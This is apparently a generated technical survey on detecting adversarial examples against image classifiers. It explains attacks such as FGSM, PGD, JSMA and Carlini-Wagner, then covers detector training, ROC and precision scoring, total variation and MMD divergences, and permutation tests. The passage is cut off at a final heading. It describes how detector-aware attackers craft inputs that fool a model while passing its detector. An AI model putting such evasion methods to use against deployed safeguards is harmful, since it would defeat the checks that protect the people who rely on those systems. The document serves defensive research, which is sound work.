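# Detecting adversarial examples with classifiers trained on clean and adversarial features

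## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "truck" or "dog". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda correctly, but labelled an altered copy a gibbon with high confidence, though a person can see no difference between the two.

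Defenders can try to make the model itself harder to fool, or they can put a detector in front of it that labels each input clean or adversarial, and reject the inputs it flags. When Carlini and Wagner (2017) surveyed the field in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, no defence had yet got models to classify adversarial examples correctly, and researchers were turning to detection instead. Many of the resulting detectors are themselves classifiers. Their makers collect adversarial inputs and clean ones, which nobody has altered to fool the model, find a measurable difference between the two sets, and train a classifier on that difference.

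### What counts as adversarial

Write f(x) for the label that a model gives to an input x. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, define the attacker's task as finding an x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

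MNIST is a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a 28-by-28 greyscale image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 produces a change of 784 in L0, 0.1 in L∞ and 2.8 in L2. Flipping eight pixels from black to white produces a change of 8 in L0, 1 in L∞ and about 2.8 in L2. The two changes are about the same size in L2, but the first looks like a faint haze and the second like a few specks of dirt. A detector trained to spot the haze won't necessarily spot the specks.

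*Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) defines the problem without a budget, as finding the smallest change that gives the input a different label. With or without a budget, an attack can be targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label, or untargeted, where any wrong label will do.

### The attacks that recur

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means pushing down a loss, a number that is high when the network gets labels wrong. FGSM computes, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by ε in that direction:

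x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)),

where J is the loss, y the true label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about one step on an 8-bit brightness scale. With the much larger budget of 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

Tiny changes to individual pixels can shift a model's score a lot because their effects add up. Suppose a model scores an input by a weighted sum over n pixels, with weights of average magnitude m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply to them.

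Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, extended FGSM into the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and clips the picture to within ε of the original after each one. In their experiments, each step was one brightness unit out of 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which the literature credits to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point within ε of the original, often with several restarts. In their usual L∞ form, all three methods change most pixels slightly.

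The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes few pixels. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) compute how strongly each pixel affects each output of the network. They alter the pixels that most raise the output for the target label and lower the outputs for other labels, then repeat. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

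DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) search for the smallest change to an input that changes its label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts with the case where the boundary between two labels is flat. If a linear score w·x + b changes sign at the boundary, the nearest point on the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖ away, in a direction parallel to w. A network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool approximates it as flat near the current point, steps to that flat boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Its changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

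C&W, in its L2 form, uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ falls as the target label overtakes its rivals and stops falling once the target leads by a chosen margin κ. A search over c finds the best trade between a small change and a successful one. With κ at zero the result is only just misclassified, and with a large κ the model is confidently wrong. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the attack needed a mean L2 change of 0.17 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, where DeepFool needed 0.85. An L0 version of C&W altered 16 pixels on an average MNIST digit, against at least 45 for JSMA.

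AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and a model fails on an image if any one of them succeeds. The set includes Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, and Square Attack, which tries changes to randomly placed square patches of the image and needs no gradients.

### How a detector is built

The method for training a detector has changed little since 2016. A researcher attacks a trained model on its own training images, then labels the clean images 0 and the altered ones 1. The researcher then computes features of each image, meaning any numbers the detector will take as input, and fits a classifier to the labelled features. At run time, the system rejects any input the classifier labels 1. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes IBM's open-source toolkit, which implements this procedure. One of the toolkit's detectors takes the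 raw input, and another takes the activations, or outputs, of one chosen layer of the protected model.

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the current approach. It reduces each picture to 51 numbers: 9 from its frequency spectrum, 39 from its brightness gradients, 2 from edges and texture, and 1 that measures how far the picture lies from a reference set of clean pictures, using a distance between distributions called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A small classifier that takes these numbers as input reached 97.8% to 99.75% accuracy when training and test used the same attack, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they used different ones. Reducing the features further can cause detection errors. *NCCR* (2025) tested this by summarising its own measure, also named NCCR, as a single distance for each input. Clean inputs tend to score lower than adversarial ones, but the highest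 clean score exceeds the lowest adversarial score, so every cut-off misclassifies some inputs. The study attributes this to information lost in computing the distance, and it trains its classifier on the NCCR values themselves.

Because attacks often fail, anyone following this recipe must decide which altered images to label 1. Kurakin and colleagues found that FGSM with a very small perturbation budget only halved a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the network still classified many of the altered pictures correctly. A detector trained on those pictures too learns to recognise traces of the attack, whether or not the attack succeeded. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks when they compute a detection rate.

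A detector that follows this recipe is a discriminative classifier. It learns a boundary between two labelled groups without modelling how either group is distributed. A density model instead estimates how common each combination of features is among clean inputs and flags rare ones, so it needs no adversarial examples for training. If adversarial examples cluster in a region where clean inputs are also common, a density model misses them, but a discriminative classifier may still separate the two groups. A density model will probably flag a new attack that produces features unlike anything in the training data. The discriminative classifier's output on those features is close to arbitrary, because it had no training examples near them to fit its boundary.

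The shape of the boundary depends on the classifier. A linear support vector machine (SVM) gives each feature a weight and flags an input z when w·z + b is positive. Training picks the flat boundary with the widest margin to the nearest points on either side, with a penalty for points inside the margin or on the wrong side. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares z with training points zᵢ that it has kept. Each contributes an amount proportional to exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²), which is near 1 for a close neighbour and near 0 for a distant one. Adversarial neighbours raise the score and clean neighbours lower it, so the boundary can curve around clusters, more tightly as γ grows. In a small neural network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through a fixed function such as 1/(1 + e^(−t)). An output neuron then combines the results in the same way.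 With enough hidden neurons, the boundary can take almost any shape, which gradient descent on the labelled examples determines.

For inputs far from all its stored points, an RBF detector's score approaches the constant b, so its classification depends only on the sign of b. A linear detector that takes raw pixels has the same weakness as a linear image model. By changing each pixel value by at most ε, an attacker can shift its score by up to ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of pixel values.

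### How detectors are scored

Most detectors output a score, and the operator rejects inputs that score above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores give an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would use, such as those that reject half of all clean inputs.

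Many studies report accuracy on a balanced test set, with as many adversarial inputs as clean ones. This hides how many alarms would be false when adversarial inputs are rare. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% scores 92.5% on a balanced set. If 1 input in 100 is adversarial, then out of 10,000 inputs the detector flags 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. If 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial, fewer than 1 alarm in 500 is correct.

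*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) studies models that process images and text together. It sets the detection threshold to flag 2% of the clean images in a development set. The false positive rate will be about the same in ordinary use if the clean images there resemble the development set. The study also reports precision, the share of alarms that are right, on a balanced test set (half clean, half adversarial), but precision changes with the share of inputs that are adversarial. A detector that caught every attack at a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of 98% on the balanced set and about 34% where 1 input in 100 is adversarial.

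The choice of attacks in the test set matters just as much. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains and tests a separate detector for each of five attacks. It also tests a detector trained only on PGD examples against examples from C&W, AutoAttack and two other methods, and reports that ROC-AUC stays high. This cross-attack test is more informative because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

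Both designs still assume that the attacker ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker unaware of the detector attacks the model alone, a fixed attack. They regard this as the weakest test, one that any detector should pass.
- An attacker aware of the design knows what kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data. Such an attacker can train a copy on similar data and attack that, since examples that fool one model often fool another.
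- An attacker aware of the parameters can search directly for inputs that fool the model and pass the detector at the same time.

An attack that uses either of the last two kinds of knowledge is detector-aware. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) warns that a detector can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker includes the detector's score in the search.

Every score described above compares two fixed collections of inputs, as does any measure of the distance between them. Clean inputs occur naturally and change little, but an attacker can choose the attack, norm and budget used to make the adversarial ones, and may know what the detector looks for. This raises the question of whether a measured gap between the two distributions justifies training a classifier on it to decide which inputs to reject.

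## What a divergence between two distributions says about a classifier

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, P is the distribution of a detector's features over clean inputs, and Q is the distribution over adversarial examples from a particular attack. Researchers have reported gaps between P and Q using several divergences, which differ in what they imply about a detector. Total variation distance (TV) exactly determines the accuracy of the best possible detector, but it is very hard to estimate. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is easy to estimate, and a large value guarantees that a useful detector exists, but a small value leaves open whether one exists.

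### Total variation distance and the best possible accuracy

TV is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event A:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Here "sup" means the largest value over all choices of A. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same value. If P and Q have densities p and q, TV also equals half the area between the two curves, ½∫|p − q|.

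Choosing a detector amounts to choosing an event. A detector flags every input whose features fall in some region A, so its true positive rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). With equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, its accuracy is

½·Q(A) + ½·(1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½·(Q(A) − P(A)).

The best region makes Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible, and the largest possible value is TV. Hence

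best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

The region that achieves this contains every point where q exceeds p. Suppose a feature takes three values, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for clean inputs and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for adversarial ones. The best detector flags inputs with the third value, which are 50% of the adversarial inputs and 20% of the clean ones. It is right 65% of the time, which matches a TV of 0.3 and is the highest accuracy a classifier of any size can reach on that feature.

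The true positive rate minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV, whatever the mix of inputs. A detector that catches 90% of adversarial inputs and flags 5% of clean ones needs a TV of at least 0.85. The accuracy formula does depend on the mix. If 1 input in 100 is adversarial, the most accurate rule flags a point only where q is more than 99 times p. If no such points exist, that rule flags nothing and is right 99% of the time.

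TV also depends on the features. Every region of feature space corresponds to a region of input space, so computing features from the input can lower TV but never raise it. If the clean and adversarial distributions of a network's hidden-layer activations differ, the pixel distributions must differ too. The pixel distributions may still differ when the activation distributions match.

When features are continuous, the TV between two samples is not a useful estimate of the TV between their distributions. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) explain why in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*. The set of points in a sample has probability 1 in the sample and probability 0 under the distribution that produced it, so the TV between the two is at its maximum, however large the sample is. They cite a proof by Devroye and Györfi that, for any method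 of estimating a distribution from samples, there is some distribution that the estimate misses by more than 0.25 in TV at every sample size. Researchers therefore search over a limited set of events or functions. The kernel determines this set for MMD, and the architecture determines it for a trained classifier.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and energy distance

Let f be a function that gives each input a score. If the average score differs between clean and adversarial inputs, their distributions P and Q must differ. When f can be any function with values between −1 and 1, the largest possible difference in averages is 2·TV, where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference over a smaller set of functions.

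A kernel k(x, y) measures how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2τ²)), is the RBF kernel of an SVM with γ written as 1/(2τ²). Points much further apart than the width τ count as almost entirely dissimilar. Each kernel generates a space of functions, which consists of weighted sums of bumps k(·, z) centred on various points z, along with the limits of such sums. The norm ‖f‖ in this space is large for functions that are tall or that change sharply over distances shorter than τ. MMD is the largest difference in averages among functions with norm at most 1:

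MMD(P, Q) = sup over ‖f‖ ≤ 1 of |E f(X) − E f(Y)|,

where X is a draw from P, Y is a draw from Q, and E denotes an average.

This looks hard to compute, but it has a simple closed form, which *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (2025), a paper on scoring generated graphs, derives in a few lines. In this space, f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x). So E f(X) is the inner product of f with the average bump μ_P = E k(·, X), and the difference in averages is the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. An inner product is largest when the two functions point in the same direction. MMD is therefore the distance ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖, and squaring it gives

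MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2·E k(X, Y),

where X′ and Y′ are independent second draws. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups.

With n clean points xᵢ and n adversarial points yᵢ, the usual unbiased estimate of MMD² is

1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i≠j} [k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)].

The sum leaves out the pairs with i = j because each point is perfectly similar to itself, so including them would inflate the result. Without them, the estimate can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero. A version that keeps them is never negative, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that its error in estimating MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in any number of dimensions, provided the kernel is bounded.

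A kernel is called characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are equal. Gaussian and Matérn kernels are characteristic, according to *An Overview of Causal Inference using Kernel Embeddings* (2024). The linear kernel x·y is not, because it compares only the means, so two distributions with the same mean and different spreads have an MMD of zero. MMD can also be zero for different distributions when a Gaussian kernel is applied to computed features. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that such a kernel is characteristic for the inputs only if no two inputs share the same features.

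Energy distance works with distances in place of similarities:

2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

The energy distance is also a squared MMD with the kernel k(x, y) = ‖x − z‖ + ‖y − z‖ − ‖x − y‖, where z is any fixed point, because every term that contains z cancels in the formula for MMD². This kernel has no width to choose. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) used both measures on adversarial inputs in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*.

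### A bound that runs one way

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k(x, x). If k(x, x) is at most 1, as it is for a Gaussian kernel, every function that MMD considers stays between −1 and 1. For such a function,

E f(X) − E f(Y) = ∫f·(p − q) ≤ ∫|p − q| = 2·TV.

It follows that TV ≥ MMD/2. Sriperumbudur and colleagues state the bound without dividing by 2, because their TV ranges from 0 to 2. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) also describes MMD as a restricted form of TV.

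An MMD of 0.4 therefore guarantees that some detector is right at least 60% of the time on balanced data. One such detector uses the witness function f, which attains the MMD, with its sign chosen so that f averages higher on adversarial inputs. The detector flags each input x with probability (1 + f(x))/2, so its accuracy is exactly ½ + MMD/4. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), the seemingly more natural rule of flagging x whenever f(x) is positive performs close to the worst possible when P and Q are close.

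The bound is uninformative when MMD is small, because P and Q can differ completely in ways that barely affect the average of any smooth function. MMD is then close to 0 while TV is 1. Milder versions of this problem occur with real attacks. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *USAD* that the MMD values of clean and adversarial batches overlapped heavily, although the variance of their features clearly separated them.

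The energy-distance kernel can exceed 1, so the bound on TV must be rescaled. If k(x, x) is at most C, then TV ≥ MMD/(2√C). For MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and the kernel's reference point z at mid-grey, C is 28, so TV ≥ MMD/10.6, where MMD is the square root of the energy distance.

### The permutation test

Any two finite samples differ a little, even when they come from the same distribution. A two-sample test decides whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The permutation test, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, has five steps:

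1. Compute the MMD between the two samples and call it a.
2. Pool the samples, shuffle them, and deal them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the new sets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Reject the hypothesis that P = Q if a exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the shuffled values.

With α at 0.05 and 1,000 shuffles, the test rejects when the observed value a exceeds about 950 of the shuffled values. If P and Q are equal, the labels "clean" and "adversarial" are arbitrary and a is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the test wrongly rejects about 5% of the time. This holds only if the draws are independent, and several altered copies of the same picture are not.

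Very small samples can't produce a rejection. Suppose three clean values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and three adversarial ones are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 20 ways to split six values into two labelled sets of three. Two of them, the original and the one with the labels swapped, give the largest MMD, so even this perfect separation arises by chance 10% of the time.

A test's power is the probability that it reports a difference when there is one. A test is consistent if its power approaches 1 as the samples grow, for every pair of unequal distributions. Liu and colleagues give the power of the MMD test for large n as roughly

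Φ(√n·MMD²/σ),

where σ measures the noise in the estimate and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Because √n grows without limit, any MMD above zero eventually leads to near-certain rejection. Consistency therefore promises that a large enough sample will reveal a difference of any size, including one too small to be useful. A tiny p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when P = Q, is compatible with a TV of 0.9 or 0.01.

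A rejection also does not show that an attack caused the difference. Liu and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, a set of ordinary photographs that researchers collected as a new test set to match CIFAR-10. Neither set had been attacked, but with 1,031 images from each, their strongest test reported a difference in 74% of runs.

### Worked examples

Suppose a feature is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 for clean inputs and 0.2 for adversarial ones. With 1,000 samples of each, the difference between the sample means has a standard error of √(2/1000), about 0.045, so the true difference of 0.2 is about 4.5 standard errors. If the true means were equal, a difference that large would occur in about one in 130,000 experiments.

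The best classifier of single draws puts its cut-off halfway, at 0.1. It is right with probability Φ(0.1), or 54%, so TV is 0.08. If the defender moves the cut-off so that only 5% of clean inputs raise an alarm, the detector catches 7% of the adversarial ones. With 100,000 draws of each, z rises to about 45, but the best accuracy on a single draw is still 54%.

The gap is more useful for batches than for single inputs. If 100 inputs all come from the same distribution, comparing their average with 0.1 identifies that distribution 84% of the time. Grosse and colleagues likewise say that the main limitation of statistical tests is that they cannot pick out individual adversarial inputs.

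Suppose a clean value is a random even multiple of 1/256, from 0 to 254/256, and an adversarial value is a random odd multiple, from 1/256 to 255/256. Each distribution is the other shifted by 1/256. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the MMD is about 0.0035, because smooth functions hardly change over that distance. A test on the means is also unlikely to detect the difference, since 1,000 draws from each distribution give a z of about 0.3. But multiplying a value by 256 and reading its last binary digit separates the two groups perfectly, so TV is 1.

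A narrower kernel raises the bound somewhat. If τ is far below 1/256, only identical values count as similar, and the MMD rises to 0.125. The TV must then be at least 0.0625, which is still far below 1.

MMD can also shrink while classification gets easier. Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out the MMD between two normal distributions in d dimensions whose means differ by 1 in every coordinate, with variance 2 and a kernel width of 1. It is

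5^(−d/4)·√(2 − 2e^(−d/10)).

In one dimension the MMD is 0.29, and the best classifier is right 64% of the time. In 20 dimensions the MMD falls to 0.0004, but the best accuracy rises to 94% because each coordinate adds evidence. The MMD falls because nearly all pairs of points in 20 dimensions are much further apart than τ, so the kernel is close to zero for almost every pair. Setting τ² to 80, the average squared distance between two draws from the same distribution, raises the MMD to about 0.37.

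| Pair of distributions | MMD (τ = 1) | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normals with means 0.2 apart | 0.088 | 0.08 | 54% |
| Even and odd multiples of 1/256 | 0.0035 | 1 | 100% |
| 20-dimensional normals | 0.0004 | 0.89 | 94% |

The pair with the largest MMD is the hardest to classify. MMD values are comparable only when the kernel and the data are similar, and even then they can't be converted into classifier accuracies.

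### Training a classifier as a measurement

Conversely, researchers can use a classifier to test whether two distributions differ. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to the statistician Jerome Friedman. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, developed the version that became standard. They label one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffle the data, and split it into training and held-out sets. They then train a classifier on the training set, measure its accuracy on the held-out set, and compute a p-value.

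If P and Q are equal, no classifier can beat guessing. A classifier's accuracy on n held-out inputs is then roughly normally distributed, with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 inputs, any accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level.

The accuracy also measures the size of the gap. Since no classifier can exceed (1 + TV)/2, a classifier with accuracy a shows that

TV ≥ 2a − 1.

The measured accuracy includes sampling error. If a detector is right on 90% of 2,000 held-out inputs, half of them clean, its true accuracy is very likely at least 88.9%, so TV is very likely at least 0.78. The inputs must be held out because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data and score 100% even when P and Q are the same. FeatureLens was at least 97.8% accurate against familiar attacks. If its test sets were balanced, the TV between clean and attacked pictures, in its 51 features, is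 about 0.96 or more.

Training a detector and testing it on fresh data therefore measures divergence, so a researcher who plans to do that gains little from running an MMD test first. The detector's test accuracy gives a lower bound on TV and also measures how well the detector can tell which inputs to reject. For the two normals with means 0.2 apart, a classifier would be only about 54% accurate, even though the MMD test would give a tiny p-value.

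Low accuracy doesn't prove that TV is small, since the classifier may be of the wrong kind. For example, the best single cut-off separates the even and odd multiples of 1/256 with only 50.4% accuracy. High accuracy proves that P and Q differ, but the difference may have little to do with what the researcher had in mind. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found this when they compared real photographs with images synthesised by generative adversarial networks. Working from raw pixels, their tests separated the two almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators had left faint checkerboard patterns. The researchers then switched to features from a network trained on natural photographs, so that the tests would respond to how natural the images looked.

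A detector of adversarial examples could rely on a similarly incidental difference. If the clean images have whole-number brightness values and the attack's output is unrounded, a classifier can reach 100% accuracy by checking for fractions. The resulting bound on TV would be correct for those two sets of files, but it would no longer hold once an attacker rounded the output.

### MMD and kernel classifiers

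Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that MMD measures how well a classifier can do under an unusual loss. Suppose inputs from P and Q are equally common, and a classifier outputs a number f(x), with positive values meaning P and negative values meaning Q. Let the loss be −2f(x) for an input from P and +2f(x) for one from Q. The average loss, or risk, is then E f(Y) − E f(X), where X is drawn from P and Y from Q. The lowest risk over functions with norm at most 1 is −MMD. If the functions can take any values between −1 and 1, the lowest risk is −2·TV.

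This loss rewards large outputs on the correct side and doesn't count mistakes. A function can therefore reach a fairly high MMD by giving a few points extreme scores while misclassifying many others. An SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is +1 or −1 depending on the group. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite a result by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan that the lowest possible hinge risk is 1 − TV for groups of equal size and with no restriction on f.

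The witness function also gives a simple classifier, called a Parzen window classifier. It computes a new input's average similarity to the clean sample and to the adversarial sample, and chooses the group with the higher average. Every training point has equal weight within its group. An RBF SVM also computes a weighted sum of similarities, but training sets the weights, and most points far from the boundary get a weight of zero.

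MMD also limits an SVM's margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest training points. Suppose an SVM separates the two training samples completely, so that f is at least 1 on one and at most −1 on the other. The averages of f on the two samples then differ by at least 2. That difference can't exceed ‖f‖ times the MMD between the samples, and the margin is 1/‖f‖, so

margin ≤ MMD/2.

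When the MMD is small, the SVM can thus separate the two distributions only with a function that has a large norm, which means a boundary that bends sharply. For the even and odd multiples of 1/256 with a kernel width of 1, any separating function needs a norm of at least 577. Such functions are sensitive to small changes in their input and usually take a lot of data to learn. A large MMD doesn't guarantee a wide margin, because a few overlapping points can make perfect separation impossible.

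### When classifier tests have less power

A classifier test can miss differences that an MMD test would find in the same data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives two causes: the test can't use its training data to compute the result, and counting right and wrong answers is a coarse measure. For the two normals with means 0.2 apart, a one-sided test on all 2,000 draws detects the difference 99.8% of the time. If half the draws go to training and training finds the ideal cut-off, the accuracy test detects it about 81% of the time, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula.

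Liu and colleagues trace the second cause to the kernel. They prove that an accuracy test is an MMD test in disguise. Its kernel is ¼ when the classifier places both points on the positive side and 0 otherwise, and the resulting MMD equals |accuracy − ½|. Such a kernel treats a point deep inside one group's territory exactly like a point on the boundary, which makes the result noisier. Comparing the average classifier score of the two samples keeps the information about confidence. Liu and colleagues measured the power of both classifier tests against MMD with a Gaussian kernel of tuned width and MMD with a kernel learned by a neural network:

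| Test | Real and generated digits (400 of each) | Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons (5,000 of each) | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 (1,031 of each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Average classifier score | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| MMD, learned kernel | 0.996 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The learned kernel has the most power in every column. With a plain Gaussian kernel, MMD has more power than the classifiers on the four-dimensional collision data, but less on both sets of images. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also found that their neural-network test had more power than MMD (1.00 against 0.91) when telling conference papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning. So the claim that MMD tests are more powerful holds only when the kernel suits the data.

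Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, compared a test based on classifier accuracy with the best possible test. They studied two normal distributions with the same known covariance and possibly different means, a setting simple enough for exact analysis. Their classifier was Fisher's linear discriminant, which draws a flat boundary between the two sample means. They found that the sample size this test needs grows at the same rate as for the best possible test but is larger by a constant factor. Their formulas imply that this factor is about 2.5 when the difference between the means is small.

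The same formulas show how much easier it is to detect a difference between two distributions than to classify with it. Suppose the data have 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and the means are one standard deviation apart. With 300 samples from each distribution, the best test at the 5% level has a power of about 97%. Fisher's discriminant, trained on the same 600 samples, classifies only 58% of new inputs correctly, while a classifier using the true means would reach 69%. More training data would bring the discriminant closer to 69% but not above it, because the distributions overlap.

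The power that classifier tests lose matters little when building a detector. If a detector is right 90% of the time, testing it on 20 held-out inputs gives a significant result about 99% of the time. Power is low only when accuracy is close to 50%, and a detector that weak would be useless for rejecting individual inputs.

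## Early 2017: statistical tests and an extra class for adversarial inputs

In February 2017, Grosse and colleagues, at Saarland University and Penn State University, argued that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from training data. They measured the difference and ran a two-sample test on it. Because the test worked only on batches of inputs, they then trained models with an extra output class for adversarial ones. Later papers usually cite the study for this extra class. Carlini and Wagner reported in May 2017 that stronger attacks defeat the approach, and Grosse and colleagues conceded this in their October 2017 revision.

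The experiments used MNIST images and two other datasets, DREBIN and MicroRNA. DREBIN covers 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and records which of 545,333 features each app has. The researchers kept 955 of those features. MicroRNA has five measurements for each of 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of which came from breast cancer patients.

Besides using FGSM and JSMA, the researchers attacked two older kinds of model, linear SVMs and decision trees. The SVM attack moves an input at right angles to the model's decision boundary, which changes many features slightly, much as FGSM does. The decision-tree attack changes very few features, averaging one pixel on MNIST. A decision tree checks one feature at each fork until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. The attack finds the nearest leaf with a different label, changes the feature checked at the fork where the paths to the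 two leaves split, and repeats this until the label changes.

### Why adversarial inputs should differ from training data

Grosse and colleagues assume that each class has a real distribution, which a classifier can only approximate from a limited number of examples. An altered picture of a 7 is still a 7, so they say it fits the real distribution. But they argue that adversarial examples can't follow the learned distribution, because the classifier would then label them correctly. A consistent statistical test should therefore detect the difference, given enough examples.

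The argument has a gap. A two-sample test compares sets of data, and by the researchers' definitions the training images come from the real distribution, while the learned distribution is the classifier's approximation to it. Showing that adversarial examples depart from the approximation doesn't show that they depart from the training images. If adversarial 7s were distributed exactly like real 7s, a test against training images would find no difference. But an image can be a 7 without being typical of real 7s. A 7 covered in grey haze is still a 7, though such images hardly ever occur naturally.

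Models make mistakes on clean data (the MNIST network misclassified 0.8% of clean test digits), so misclassification alone does not put an input outside the clean distribution either. The argument works better as a comparison of error rates. Let E be the set of images the model misclassifies, and assume every image has one correct label. Clean images fall in E with probability 0.008, and successful adversarial examples always do, so the TV between the two distributions is at least 1 − 0.008 = 0.992. For the decision tree, which classified only 67.4% of clean digits correctly, the same reasoning gives at least 0.674.

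So the conclusion that the distributions differ is correct, and for an accurate model the difference is large. But the difference is hard to use, because the detector behind this bound flags exactly the inputs that the model misclassifies, and a defender would need the correct labels to build it. The difference also doesn't have to come from tampering. The distribution of unaltered digits that the network misclassifies is also at least 0.992 away from that of all clean digits.

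*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes a case where individual adversarial inputs look ordinary. The task is to classify points by which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres they lie on, with points drawn uniformly from each sphere. Some trained models misclassified fewer than 1 random point in 10 million, yet most points lay close to a misclassified point on the same sphere. Those misclassified points have the same density under the clean distribution as the other points on their sphere, so a detector that looks for rare inputs could not pick them out.

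The argument also does not establish whether a particular test will detect the difference in a sample of practical size, or whether two attacks produce the same difference. Grosse and colleagues treat the sample size as a hypothesis to check by experiment, and acknowledge that they could check it only against existing attacks.

### Distances on MNIST

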